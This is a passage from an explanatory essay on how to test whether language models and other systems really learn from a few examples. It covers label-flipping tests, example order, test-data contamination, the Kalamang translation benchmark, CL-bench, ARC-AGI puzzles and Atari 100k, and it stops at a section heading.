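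Extracting answers from a model's output can make a formatting problem look like a failure to learn. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested four language models on nine artificial tasks. On a yes-or-no task about paths through mazes, the models averaged 9% with two examples and no instruction, and 77% with 100 examples. Guessing would score about 50%, so ignorance of the task cannot explain the 9%. Many answers were in the wrong format, and de Wynter scored those as zero. A tester should report the share of unreadable answers for each number of examples, or the learning curve will partly show how quickly the model learns the format.

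Finally, the tester repeats the procedure with different examples and orders. Brown's team drew new examples for every query, which gives a good estimate of average performance. As with image classifiers, a user who will rely on one set of examples also needs to know how much performance varies between sets.

### What GPT-3 showed

Brown and colleagues called a test "few-shot" when they gave GPT-3 as many worked examples as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100. They counted examples in total, not per class as in an N-way k-shot test. In their one-shot and zero-shot tests, they included an instruction. The table shows some of their results.

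| Task | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The examples cannot have taught GPT-3 the answers to new trivia questions, so TriviaQA mostly measures knowledge from pretraining. On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompt presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which let the model infer that the answer was exactly one word. The zero-shot prompt had a different format, so the 10-point gain reflects both the examples and the change in format.

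The symbol task is better evidence of learning, because GPT-3 could rarely do it without examples. But every answer was one of the 10,000 most common English words of suitable length, so the model had already learned the words it had to recover. GPT-3 failed completely at reversing the letters of a word. With 32 examples, it scored 49.4% at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which is no better than guessing. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it averaged 71.8, compared with 89.0 for the best system trained on the full datasets.

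Larger models often benefited more from examples, which is why the paper attracted so much attention. But Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from scratch or recognised them from its training. They suggested that the answer varies by task, since translation was clearly learned in pretraining but unscrambling words was more likely to be learned from scratch.

### How a model can copy a pattern

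These language models are transformers, which contain many attention heads. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight according to how well it matches a query computed from the current token, then copies information from the tokens with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers can work together to continue a pattern.

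In the sequence "dax blue wug green dax", the head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "blue" also records that "dax" came before it. At the final "dax", the head in the later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position that records "dax" as its predecessor. That position holds "blue", so the head raises the probability that "blue" comes next. This procedure works for any pair of tokens, including a pair that never occurred together in training.

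A new museum comment will rarely repeat an old one, so literal copying is not enough. Olsson and colleagues propose that similar heads also match text that is alike but not identical. For example, "The queue was endless" resembles "we waited an hour", so the label "complaint" carries over. They found that induction heads form at the same stage of training when models suddenly get better at using earlier text, and that disabling the heads in small models greatly weakens this ability. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. They also measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by accuracy on a few-shot task.

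*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct experiment on larger models, in which researchers disabled the induction heads and asked the models to predict invented token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. The induction heads are therefore a cause of these models' ability to predict this kind of pattern, but the result may not hold for the largest language models, which are hundreds of times bigger.

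A model learns this method slowly during training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

### Recognising a task and learning a new one

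Examples in a prompt can help a model identify the task even if they add nothing to its abilities, an effect called task recognition. Suppose a prompt lists English sentences with their French translations, and the model initially assigns a probability of 10% to the text being a list of translations. If each example is four times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternatives, three examples raise the probability to about 88% (odds of 0.1 × 4³ to 0.9), and five raise it to about 99%. The model becomes more likely to respond in French, although its ability to translate hasn't improved.

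In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that the pretraining text is a mixture of many tasks and proved that, under mild conditions, a model can identify the right one from a limited number of examples. They concluded that in this setting in-context learning is more a matter of identifying a task than of learning it. The proof does not cover tasks missing from the mixture.

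For such a task, the model has to work out the relation between inputs and answers from the examples, which is called task learning. Transformers can do this in principle. Suppose the rule is y = w × x, with w unknown. An ordinary learning algorithm, gradient descent, could start at w = 0 and reduce the squared error on the examples. With a step size of η (and the error defined as half the sum of squares), its first step gives w = η × Σ yᵢxᵢ, so its prediction for a new input x is

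η × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

This is a sum of the example answers, each weighted by how well its input matches the query, and a simplified attention head computes exactly this kind of sum. More layers can carry out more steps. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, the predictions for x = 3 after one, two and three steps are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues described this construction in 2023 and found that small transformers trained on such problems behaved much like it. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had already shown that transformers trained on linear problems could closely match standard regression methods. Wang (2026), in *From Few-Shot Learning to Data-Efficient Intelligence*, summarises a later proof that transformers can represent the algorithms of classical meta-learning, the family that includes MAML and Prototypical Networks.

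These results show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but not that pretraining on ordinary text produces those weights. The small transformers had been trained on huge numbers of problems of the same type. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular language model learns a new relation from its prompt.

### Replacing the labels

Suppose the museum's model scores 78% with no examples, 84% with five, and 82% with the same five comments labeled at random. Without the random-label test, the tester would attribute the whole 6-point gain to learning from the examples. But 4 of those points remain with random labels, so only 2 depend on correct labels. The other 4 may come from seeing the format, the permitted answers and the kind of text to expect.

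If the tester uses a separate set of 1,000 queries for each condition, the standard error of the 2-point difference is about 1.7 points, so even that difference may be due to chance. The tester should also average over many random labellings, because with two classes, a random labelling of five comments has at least four correct labels 19% of the time.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues tested six language models on examples with random labels. They used two scoring methods for each model, 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, and usually 16 examples per prompt. They tested the largest model, GPT-3, on only six of the datasets. Compared with correct labels, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with averages of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Models scored higher with examples whose labels were all wrong than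 with no examples. In three of the four cases studied in detail, these examples kept at least 92% of the gain from correctly labeled ones.

Changing other parts of the prompt lowered performance more. In most set-ups, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the researchers scored each label by its probability given the input. Accuracy rose little after the eighth example, as one would expect if the examples mainly help the model recognize a task it already knows.

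Yet a model that barely reacts to random labels may still be able to learn from labels. It can already recognize complaints, so five correct labels add little. Flipping every label is a more revealing test. If the museum's model then drops to 30%, it has followed the examples against its own prior. If it stays near 82%, the examples had little effect. The tester can also call the classes "foo" and "bar" without explaining the words in the instruction. Because these names give no clue to the classes, the model can reliably beat 50% only by using how the examples pair comments with labels.

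Jerry Wei and colleagues ran both tests in 2023 and found that small models largely ignored flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. Larger models were also better at learning meaningless labels. That year, Jane Pan and colleagues found that task recognition improved little with model size or extra examples, whereas task learning improved with both.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, responded to Min's group by examining the probabilities models assign to answers as well as their accuracy. If different labels lower the probability of a model's answer from 95% to 60%, the labels have affected the prediction, but accuracy is unchanged. The paper found that predictions almost always depend on the labels and that models can learn truly novel tasks in context, but that examples do not fully overcome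 preferences from pretraining.

### Changing the order

Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, and the order can affect a model's accuracy. In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues reported that reordering a handful of examples could raise GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews from near chance to near the best results of the time. Yao Lu and colleagues found similar swings across several text-classification tasks. They also found that an order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another.

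Zhao's group traced part of the problem to a bias towards certain answers. GPT-3 was more likely to predict labels that appeared often in the examples or near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in general. They correct for the bias by measuring it with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and dividing it out. Suppose the museum's model gives "praise" 70% and "complaint" 30% for "N/A", and 60% and 40% for a real comment. Dividing gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for praise and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for complaint. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 39% and 61%, so the answer changes from praise to complaint. The correction needs no extra labelled data, but the tester needs access to the model's probabilities.

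### Counting the examples used to choose the prompt

A tester who tries a dozen templates on 1,000 labelled comments, keeps the best, and then reports a "five-shot" result has used 1,005 labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the tester makes every choice, including the template, using only the few examples. Perez and colleagues count GPT-3's original results as tuned because Brown's team used larger labelled sets to choose prompt wordings and the number of examples.

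"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tested how much extra labelled examples help in choosing a prompt. It gave nine models of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families five examples of each of 41 factual relations, such as a person and their place of birth. Each relation had an average of 12 candidate prompt templates. One way to choose a template was cross-validation, in which the model predicts each example's answer from the other four examples. Another method, based on minimum description length, has the model predict each answer from only the examples before it, and picks the template that makes the answers most probable. The paper averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples so that the choice would not depend on one lucky order.

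Both methods chose templates that scored 5 to 7 points below the best template on held-out data. They recovered only 20% to 40% of the difference between an average template and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. There was also a 27% chance that the chosen template would score about 13% below the average one. Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work had overestimated what models could do with only a few examples.

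Choosing the examples can also use labels that don't appear in the prompt. Some systems search a large labelled pool for the items most similar to each query and put only those in the prompt. According to *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning*, performance can range from almost random to state of the art depending on the examples chosen. Searching makes sense if a labelled pool exists, but a five-example prompt drawn from 10,000 labelled comments relies on all 10,000 labels, so a fair comparison would be with a classifier trained on all of them.

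### Using hundreds of examples

GPT-3 accepted up to 2,048 tokens of input. Newer models accept far more, so testers can supply dozens or hundreds of examples, a method called many-shot prompting. On classification tasks, earlier studies found that accuracy usually keeps rising as examples are added and can rival that of a model trained further on the same data. A museum with 500 labelled comments might well prefer many-shot prompting to further training, but a good score with that many examples is not evidence of few-shot learning.

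Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested whether adding examples also helps when each one contains a full worked solution. They gave up to 128 such examples to ordinary language models and to reasoning models, which generate a long intermediate text before answering. On mathematics, more examples often lowered the scores of the ordinary models, including one with 70 billion parameters. The reasoning models QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 improved steadily. When the number of examples went from 16 to 128, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry and wrote 24% less intermediate text. With the same 128 examples but the intermediate text switched off, it scored 65.8%.

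Adding 112 worked solutions to the first 16 removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. This is a real benefit, but hardly rapid learning. The problems also came from well-known collections, so they may have been in the models' training data.

Choosing similar examples helped in sorting banking questions, but on geometry, number theory and detective stories, the most similar examples gave worse results than the least similar ones. Chung and colleagues explain that two problems can look alike but need different methods, so a worked solution to one may mislead the model on the other.

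### Older weaknesses in newer models

The order of the examples still matters, though usually less than in the early GPT-3 experiments. *Order Matters* (2025) found that reordering a fixed set of examples gave an average standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points, compared with 2.25 for choosing a different set. With a standard deviation of 1.97 points each, two equally good models could easily score 3 points apart if each were tested with one random order. Larger models were generally slightly less sensitive to order, but OpenAI's GPT-5-nano seemed more sensitive than the other small models.

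In classification, adding examples makes results less sensitive to the order of the examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, found that this sensitivity was greatest with two classes and few examples, and fell quickly as the number of examples grew. Chung's group found the opposite for worked solutions to reasoning tasks, where accuracy varied more across five random orders as the number of examples grew, in both reasoning and ordinary models. Arranging 64 worked solutions so that each led smoothly into the next raised one mathematics score by 5.42 points.

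*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) helps explain how the order of examples can affect single prompts without changing the average result. In the models it examines, the attention heads that attend to the examples favour later positions. Their attention scores are 0.5 to 0.85 higher for the last example than for the first, which would give the last example about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight, other things being equal. With twelve examples, other heads offset this preference, and reordering leaves the average result unchanged. The result for a particular prompt can still improve or worsen depending on where its most relevant example appears.

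de Wynter repeated several controls with as little natural language as possible. Some tasks asked whether a string of symbols contained "abcabb", or whether one half was the reverse of the other. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5, with up to 100 examples. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, well beyond a handful. The best averages were 94% for finding the pattern and 61% for checking the reversal, so tasks that look closely related had very different results.

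Shuffling the examples made little difference in these experiments. When there were many examples, the wording of the instruction also mattered little, and replacing it with random words worked nearly as well. In another control, GPT-4o received only examples whose correct answer was "no", and its average accuracy was at least as high as with the normal mixture. The test items were evenly divided between "yes" and "no", so always answering "no" would have been right only half the time. The model must have used the instruction, its pretraining, or what the negative examples had in common.

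The clearest weakness appeared when the test strings and the examples came from generators with different settings. Accuracy fell as the difference between the settings grew. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning were among the best on familiar strings, but their accuracy fell almost three times as steeply as that of prompts with a plain description.

de Wynter also reports that simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average performance on half of the tasks tested. This comparison says little about sample efficiency, because the simple methods could train on 2,000 items and the language models saw at most 100. The study also excluded reasoning models. de Wynter expects them to do better but to remain brittle when the data change, which is a prediction and not a result. The label experiments described above likewise go no further than GPT-4o, so a claim that a current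 reasoning model learns from its examples needs a new test with flipped or meaningless labels.

### Whether to call it learning

The argument for calling few-shot prompting "learning" rests on tasks that a model cannot do from the instruction alone. If a model correctly labels comments "foo" or "bar" after a few examples, it has acquired a relation it did not have before. Kossen's group found that models can do this with novel tasks, and the work on regression describes one way they could do it with fixed weights. It would be odd to deny that this is learning just because the examples change the network's activity and not its weights.

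*Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares neural networks with people. The researchers trained a transformer on many small category-learning tasks, froze its weights, and gave it 32 labelled items from a new task. It could then classify items it had not seen. When a simple rule defined the categories, the transformer, like people, did better if the examples came one category at a time. The researchers had arranged its training material in this way, which partly explains the resemblance. But existing language models showed the same advantage, without further training, on a task that required combining familiar parts in new ways.

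Sceptics reply that a good score does not show that the model has found the rule. The model may have recognised a familiar task, as in Wies's analysis, or relied on accidental patterns in the examples, as de Wynter's results with altered strings suggest. De Wynter accepts that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning but calls it a weak form, because a learner that had grasped how to reverse a string should be able to reverse any string.

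Part of this disagreement comes from the definition of learning. De Wynter requires low error even when the test items come from a different source than the examples. The standard theory behind the sample bound in the first section guarantees low error only on new items from the same source. By that standard, a model that fails on unusual strings may still have learned the task it was shown. But the stricter requirement is more useful for a system that will work in unfamiliar settings, and the models in de Wynter's study often did not meet it.

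What a model learns in context disappears when the session ends unless the model keeps notes, though people expect learning to last. Russin and colleagues found that when a network solves a task from its context, it makes few errors, so its weights change little even if training continues, and it retains less. They point to a similar trade-off in people, who remember less after a delay when working memory made the task easy.

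## Checking that the task is new to the model

Suppose a language model sorts 90% of the museum's comments correctly after seeing five labelled ones. It may have learned the task from those five, or its training data may have included thousands of reviews marked "positive" and "negative". The score alone does not show which, so the tester has to check what the model was trained on.

The most obvious problem is test-data contamination, where the training data include the test items with their answers. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish this from task contamination, where the training data include other examples of the same task. They argue that a model trained on such examples is no longer a zero-shot or few-shot learner on that task. Developers can also train a model on tasks made to resemble the test. This may be legitimate, but it gives the model a prior that suits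 the test, even if the training tasks and the test have no answers in common.

How much contamination matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Memorised answers don't help the museum, because all its comments are new. Task contamination may be useful to the museum, because the model can sort comments. It undermines only the claim that the model could learn an unfamiliar task equally fast.

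### Looking for earlier exposure

One check compares a model's performance on datasets published before and after its training cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting data. Li and Flanigan tried this with 12 language models from the GPT-3 era and 16 classification datasets. They tested whether each model beat the majority baseline on each dataset, meaning the score from always giving the most common label. Models beat it significantly more often on datasets published before their cutoff. From one version of GPT-3 to the next, average accuracy rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which suggests that the extra training favoured the older tasks.

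Newer datasets could simply be harder. Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult, and found that the accuracy of models trained specifically for each dataset showed no trend with its release date. A tester can also correct for difficulty by giving people the same items. Suppose a model scores 85% on old items and 70% on new ones, while people score 95% and 88%. Difficulty may then explain 7 points of the model's 15-point drop, but the other 8 need another explanation.

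A recent dataset does not guarantee a new task, either. One of the datasets came out after the cutoffs of the GPT-3 models, but its creators had already tested those models on it, and OpenAI may have trained later versions on the queries they sent. Another, on opinions in political news, dates from 2021, but its task is much the same as that of a well-known set of film reviews from 2013. Li and Flanigan found 51 pairings of a model and a dataset in which the dataset was newer than the training data and the model could not produce examples of the task. The model significantly beat the baseline in only one of these, which used the political news dataset. The newest models in the study came out in March 2023, so this result may not hold for current ones.

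Where the training data are public, a tester can search them for examples of the task. Li and Flanigan searched the small sets of extra training examples used to turn Meta's LLaMA model into Alpaca and Vicuna. Vicuna's set contained 33 examples of one reasoning task, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points above LLaMA on it. But Alpaca gained 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples, so an improvement alone does not prove contamination. A search also misses examples that are reworded, translated or stored in another format.

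Even if the training data are secret, the model's output may show traces of them. Li and Flanigan asked models to write out training examples for each task. On a database task, they also checked whether the models' answers exactly matched published ones, including table names that the prompt had not given. An exact match is strong evidence of exposure. A merely plausible example is weaker evidence now, because current models can invent one for almost any task from a description. A negative result proves little. Asking Alpaca for examples did not reveal contamination that the search had found, and the search missed contamination in Vicuna that asking revealed.

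Testers can also try to prevent exposure by keeping the test items private. This stops models from memorising the answers as long as the items do not leak, but developers can still train on public items of the same kind. Running the test through a company's online service also sends the company the questions. Developers who can submit many times also learn something about the test from their scores. On 120 private items, the measured accuracy of a system with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If a developer submits 20 equally good versions of that system whose errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 8.5 points above the true accuracy.

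The remaining option is to use rules or facts that are unlikely to have been in the model's training data, either invented ones or obscure ones, such as the rules of a little-known board game. A model cannot have memorised laws that the tester has just invented for a fictional country. However, invented laws usually resemble real ones, and they stop being new once the tester publishes them.

### Translating from one grammar book

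Garrett Tanzer and colleagues introduced Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark that uses Kalamang, an obscure, newly documented language that the model has presumably never seen. The model is given a grammar of Kalamang and must translate between Kalamang and English. Tanzer's group reported that models could do this to some extent, and suggested that they were using the book's description of the language.

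But a grammar book also contains many example sentences with translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) split the 500-page Kalamang grammar into its translated sentences and words (about 18,000 words of text) and its explanations (about 81,000). They gave each part to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 100 sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the sequences of letters and words in a translation match those in a reference translation.

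| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated sentences and words only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Five similar sentences for each word to translate | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding the explanations to the translated material made no useful difference to translation into English. It added 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues got nearly the same benefit by laying out the sentences neatly with glosses, which give the meaning and grammatical role of each part of a word. They could also predict the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The explanations themselves quote many Kalamang words, which probably accounts for much of the gain from explanations alone.

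The glosses complicate this conclusion because they are themselves a compact grammatical analysis. With the same sentences but no glosses, translation into Kalamang scored only 26.6. The 7-point difference may come from the extra word meanings or from the grammar, and the experiment cannot separate the two. In another test, the model had to pick a real Kalamang sentence over a scrambled one. Adding a list of the language's grammatical features to the translated material raised accuracy by up to 3 points, so the model could evidently use some grammar in that form.

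Gemini learned from its prompt, since its scores rose from about 12 to 34. But the prompt had over a thousand example sentences, far more than a handful, and Gemini seems to have learned mainly words and sentence patterns. Aycock's team also trained a small translation model on the book's sentences, which scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English.

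These results come mainly from one 2024 model, and newer ones may make better use of explanations. Newer models may also have trained on Kalamang, because the grammar and a dictionary are public. A rerun of MTOB should therefore include the test without the book. If a new model scores 25 with an empty prompt, the language is no longer new to it.

### Supplying new knowledge in the context

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether a model can learn from documents in its input and apply what it learned. It has 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks, all written by specialists. The specialists kept the material new by inventing it, altering real facts and definitions, or choosing very recent or specialised sources. Altered facts make the test stricter, as flipped labels do. Recent sources are a weaker safeguard because they may be in the next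 model's training data.

In one task, the model reads the manual for an invented drone-delivery system. A user wants to send hazardous goods in gusting wind and demands a command that would skip the safety checks, but the manual contains no such command. The model should refuse and offer a safe procedure built from documented commands, including one that requests airspace. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused correctly but left out the airspace request and the details of the delivery, so it met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

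Dou's team tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of tasks on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. In most tasks, the model reads an explanation of a rule and has to apply it, so it learns from instruction rather than from examples. The tasks closest to few-shot learning, where the model has to work out a pattern from data or reason about a simulated environment, were harder, with an average of 11.8% solved. When the researchers withheld the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of tasks.

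The scoring makes that last figure less convincing as evidence that the knowledge was new. Tasks have about 17 requirements on average, and a model must meet all of them to solve a task. If the requirements were independent, a model with a 75% chance of meeting each one would solve a typical task less than 1% of the time (0.75^17 = 0.8%), so it could in principle know a lot and still score close to zero. The same arithmetic makes the main results look less bleak, because a 90% chance of meeting each requirement gives a solving rate of about 17%. These figures are only a rough guide, since the requirements are not actually independent. Reporting the share of individual requirements met, with and without the documents, would be much more informative.

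A model can also fail a task for reasons other than a failure to learn. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55% involved ignoring information in the documents, 62% involved misusing that information and 35% involved breaking a formatting instruction. These categories overlap because many answers failed in several ways. *CLBench-V* (2026), a related test with pictures and documents, separates finding the relevant evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge. The best of the six models tested scored 0.28 out of 1 overall.

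GPT-5.1 also graded the answers in CL-bench. It agreed with two other models' grading more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its gradings found over 90% correct. If these percentages refer to whole tasks, they are weaker evidence of accurate grading than they appear, because a grader that failed every answer would agree with GPT-5.1 about 83% of the time.

Later results are not much higher. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports 21.1% for GPT-5.1 alone and 25.8% when it could use written skills that a system had extracted from the documents beforehand. *ContextGuard* (2026) raised a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 10.4% to 15.8% by having it check its own work. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods and found limited gains over putting all the documents in the prompt. AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench*, a third-party ranking, lists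 Tencent's Hy3 first with 23.8%, but it covers only three models and its date is unreliable. None of these results includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show what the strongest current models can do.

Future scores on *CL-bench* will need more careful checking, because Tencent Hunyuan's page for the benchmark links to a public copy of the tasks and their requirements. A developer could train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, and the model would then have seen an invented legal system in training, just as it has seen real ones.

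### Grid puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, in the same 2019 paper as his definition of intelligence. To keep the prior knowledge of people and machines comparable, he designed puzzles that require only basic knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees usually two to four pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and the correct output. It then has two attempts to produce the output for a new input, with every cell correct.

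A puzzle might use a 3 × 3 grid with a black background. In the first example, a red square moves from the top of the left column to the bottom. The rule could be that squares fall, or that the whole grid flips upside down. In the second example, a blue square moves from the centre to the bottom of the middle column. Flipping would have left it in the centre, so falling is the better explanation. The test grid has a red square at the top of the right column and a green one at the bottom. The red square should fall until it lands on the green one, so the right column of the answer is black, red and green from top to bottom, and all the other cells are black.

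Neither example shows what happens when two squares meet. A solver who gets the answer right has assumed that objects are solid, which people learn from everyday life before they see the puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but has harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes both versions as tests of passive reasoning, unlike its newer interactive games. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra is 95.0%. Human test-takers scored 60% on average, which is not the limit of what people can do.

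### Training on the puzzle during the test

One way to solve such puzzles is test-time training. The system trains on a puzzle's examples before answering it, then discards the changes to its weights before the next puzzle, just as one does when adapting an image classifier to its support set.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) used this method in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* with a network of only 18 million parameters and no pretraining on text or photographs. They first trained it on the 400 public training puzzles. Each puzzle has only a few examples, so they added 1,000 synthetic ones per puzzle from RE-ARC, a set of programs that generate new grids following the same rules. This gave about 400,000 examples.

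For each new puzzle, the system then made extra practice examples by flipping, rotating and recolouring the original ones. The two examples of the falling puzzle, in eight orientations and ten colourings, would give 160 pairs. A quarter turn makes the squares slide sideways instead of falling, so Hu's team treated each variation as a separate practice task with its own learned label. Training took about 70 seconds on one graphics card. The network then answered 510 shifted and enlarged versions of the test grid, and the system submitted the two most common answers.

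On ARC-AGI-1, a single network solved 54.5% of the puzzles and a combination of several solved 60.4%, which is about the reported human average. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to treating the grids as pictures. Language models usually receive a grid as a line of symbols, so in a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one below it are 30 symbols apart. An image network can represent the two as neighbours from the start. Its designers can also teach it that a shape is the same when it moves or grows.

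Their argument affects how to interpret the comparison with people. Human solvers have years of experience with moving, symmetrical and solid things, so when they succeed after two examples, it is partly because of visual knowledge. A language model may fail the same puzzle because it lacks a sense of space, even if it is good at learning. Chollet's restriction to basic knowledge therefore didn't give people and models equal priors.

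### Better learning or better practice?

The rise from 3.0% to 92.5% could mean that models have become better at learning from a few examples. A solver needs the examples to know what to do with a test grid, so the whole score depends on using them. Memorised answers cannot explain a high score on private puzzles, because every puzzle needs its own output, correct in every cell. Reasoning models can also propose a rule, try it on the examples and discard it if it fails, a procedure that would work on many tasks besides grids.

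The other reading is that models have been trained better on this kind of puzzle. Public puzzles are available for training, and developers can generate many more with programs like those in RE-ARC. Hu and colleagues' network scored highly after training only on such puzzles, so a high score in this format does not require broad learning ability. But their result is on the easier ARC-AGI-1, so it does not show that this training alone could produce 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

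Practice mainly helps a solver find the right rule. Two or three examples are usually enough to recognise a good rule once the solver has thought of it, because a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours can take 10^100 forms and a wrong rule will hardly ever produce the right output by accident. Thinking of the rule is harder. A solver that tries a million possible rules in random order will need about 500,000 attempts on average. If practice has placed the right rule somewhere among the first 1,000, it will need about 500. Both solvers learn from the same number of examples, but the practised one starts with a much better prior and so gets less credit under Chollet's definition. More computing time has a similar effect to practice, which is one reason to look at the cost per puzzle that ARC Prize plots beside each score.

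Both readings could be true, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed without knowing what the models trained on. If general learning ability had improved steadily while ARC-AGI-2 scores were rising, newer models would probably do better on CL-bench too, but GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1. This is only weak evidence against steady improvement, because it compares just two models and CL-bench penalises formatting mistakes heavily.

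Current models can probably infer an unseen rule from a few examples when the rule belongs to a familiar family of grid puzzles. It is still unclear how well this ability carries over to unfamiliar kinds of task. To find out, a tester could present the same sort of rules in an unfamiliar form, such as lists of events or sequences of sounds. A large drop in the models' scores would suggest that they depend on practice with grids. People would have to take the new version too, because they could no longer rely on their visual experience and their 60% score might also fall.

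## Measuring how much play a system needs when it starts from nothing

Researchers who study game-playing systems can skip pretraining so that no earlier practice contributes to the score. They start a network from random weights, let it play one game, and measure how much play it needs to learn. The network gets no clean examples, so it has to find out what works by trying actions.

These systems use reinforcement learning. At each step the system, or agent, receives an observation (here, the picture on the screen), chooses an action and receives a reward, which usually depends on the change in the game's score. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected value of

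r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.997, a point 231 steps away counts half as much as a point now. Most actions earn nothing, so when a point does come, the agent has to work out which of the earlier actions helped. If it never reaches a reward, it has nothing to work from.

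### Two hours of Atari

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test now known as Atari 100k, which uses 26 Atari games. For each game, the tester trains a new network from random weights for 100,000 steps, the two hours of play mentioned in the first section. The tester then measures the network's average score over further rounds of that game and repeats the procedure with new random weights. Many earlier systems had needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps.

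Kaiser's team chose games on which at least one of two algorithms had beaten random play within 100,000 steps. The average over these 26 games therefore probably overstates how well such systems would do on Atari games in general. Researchers have also tested new designs on these games since 2019, so a design may draw on what they learned from earlier tests, which the step count doesn't include.

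Points in one game are not comparable with points in another, so testers convert each score to a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the average human player scores 1. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and people score 14.6, so an agent that scores 20.8 has a normalised score of 41.5 / 35.3 = 1.18. The human score is a fixed level of skill, so an agent that reaches 1 after two hours has matched the average player but may have needed much more time than people did. Kaiser and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned Atari games in minutes.

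The mean score over games can mislead. Suppose an agent has normalised scores of 10, 0.5 and 0.1 on three games. Its mean is 3.53, far above the human level of 1, although it plays two of the games worse than people do. Its median is 0.5, but the median can miss poor results too, since it would stay at 0.5 if the lowest score fell to zero.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. They also suggest reporting the average shortfall below human level, so that a very high score on one game cannot hide failures on the others. For the three invented scores, the shortfalls are 0, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.47.

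### How many training runs are enough

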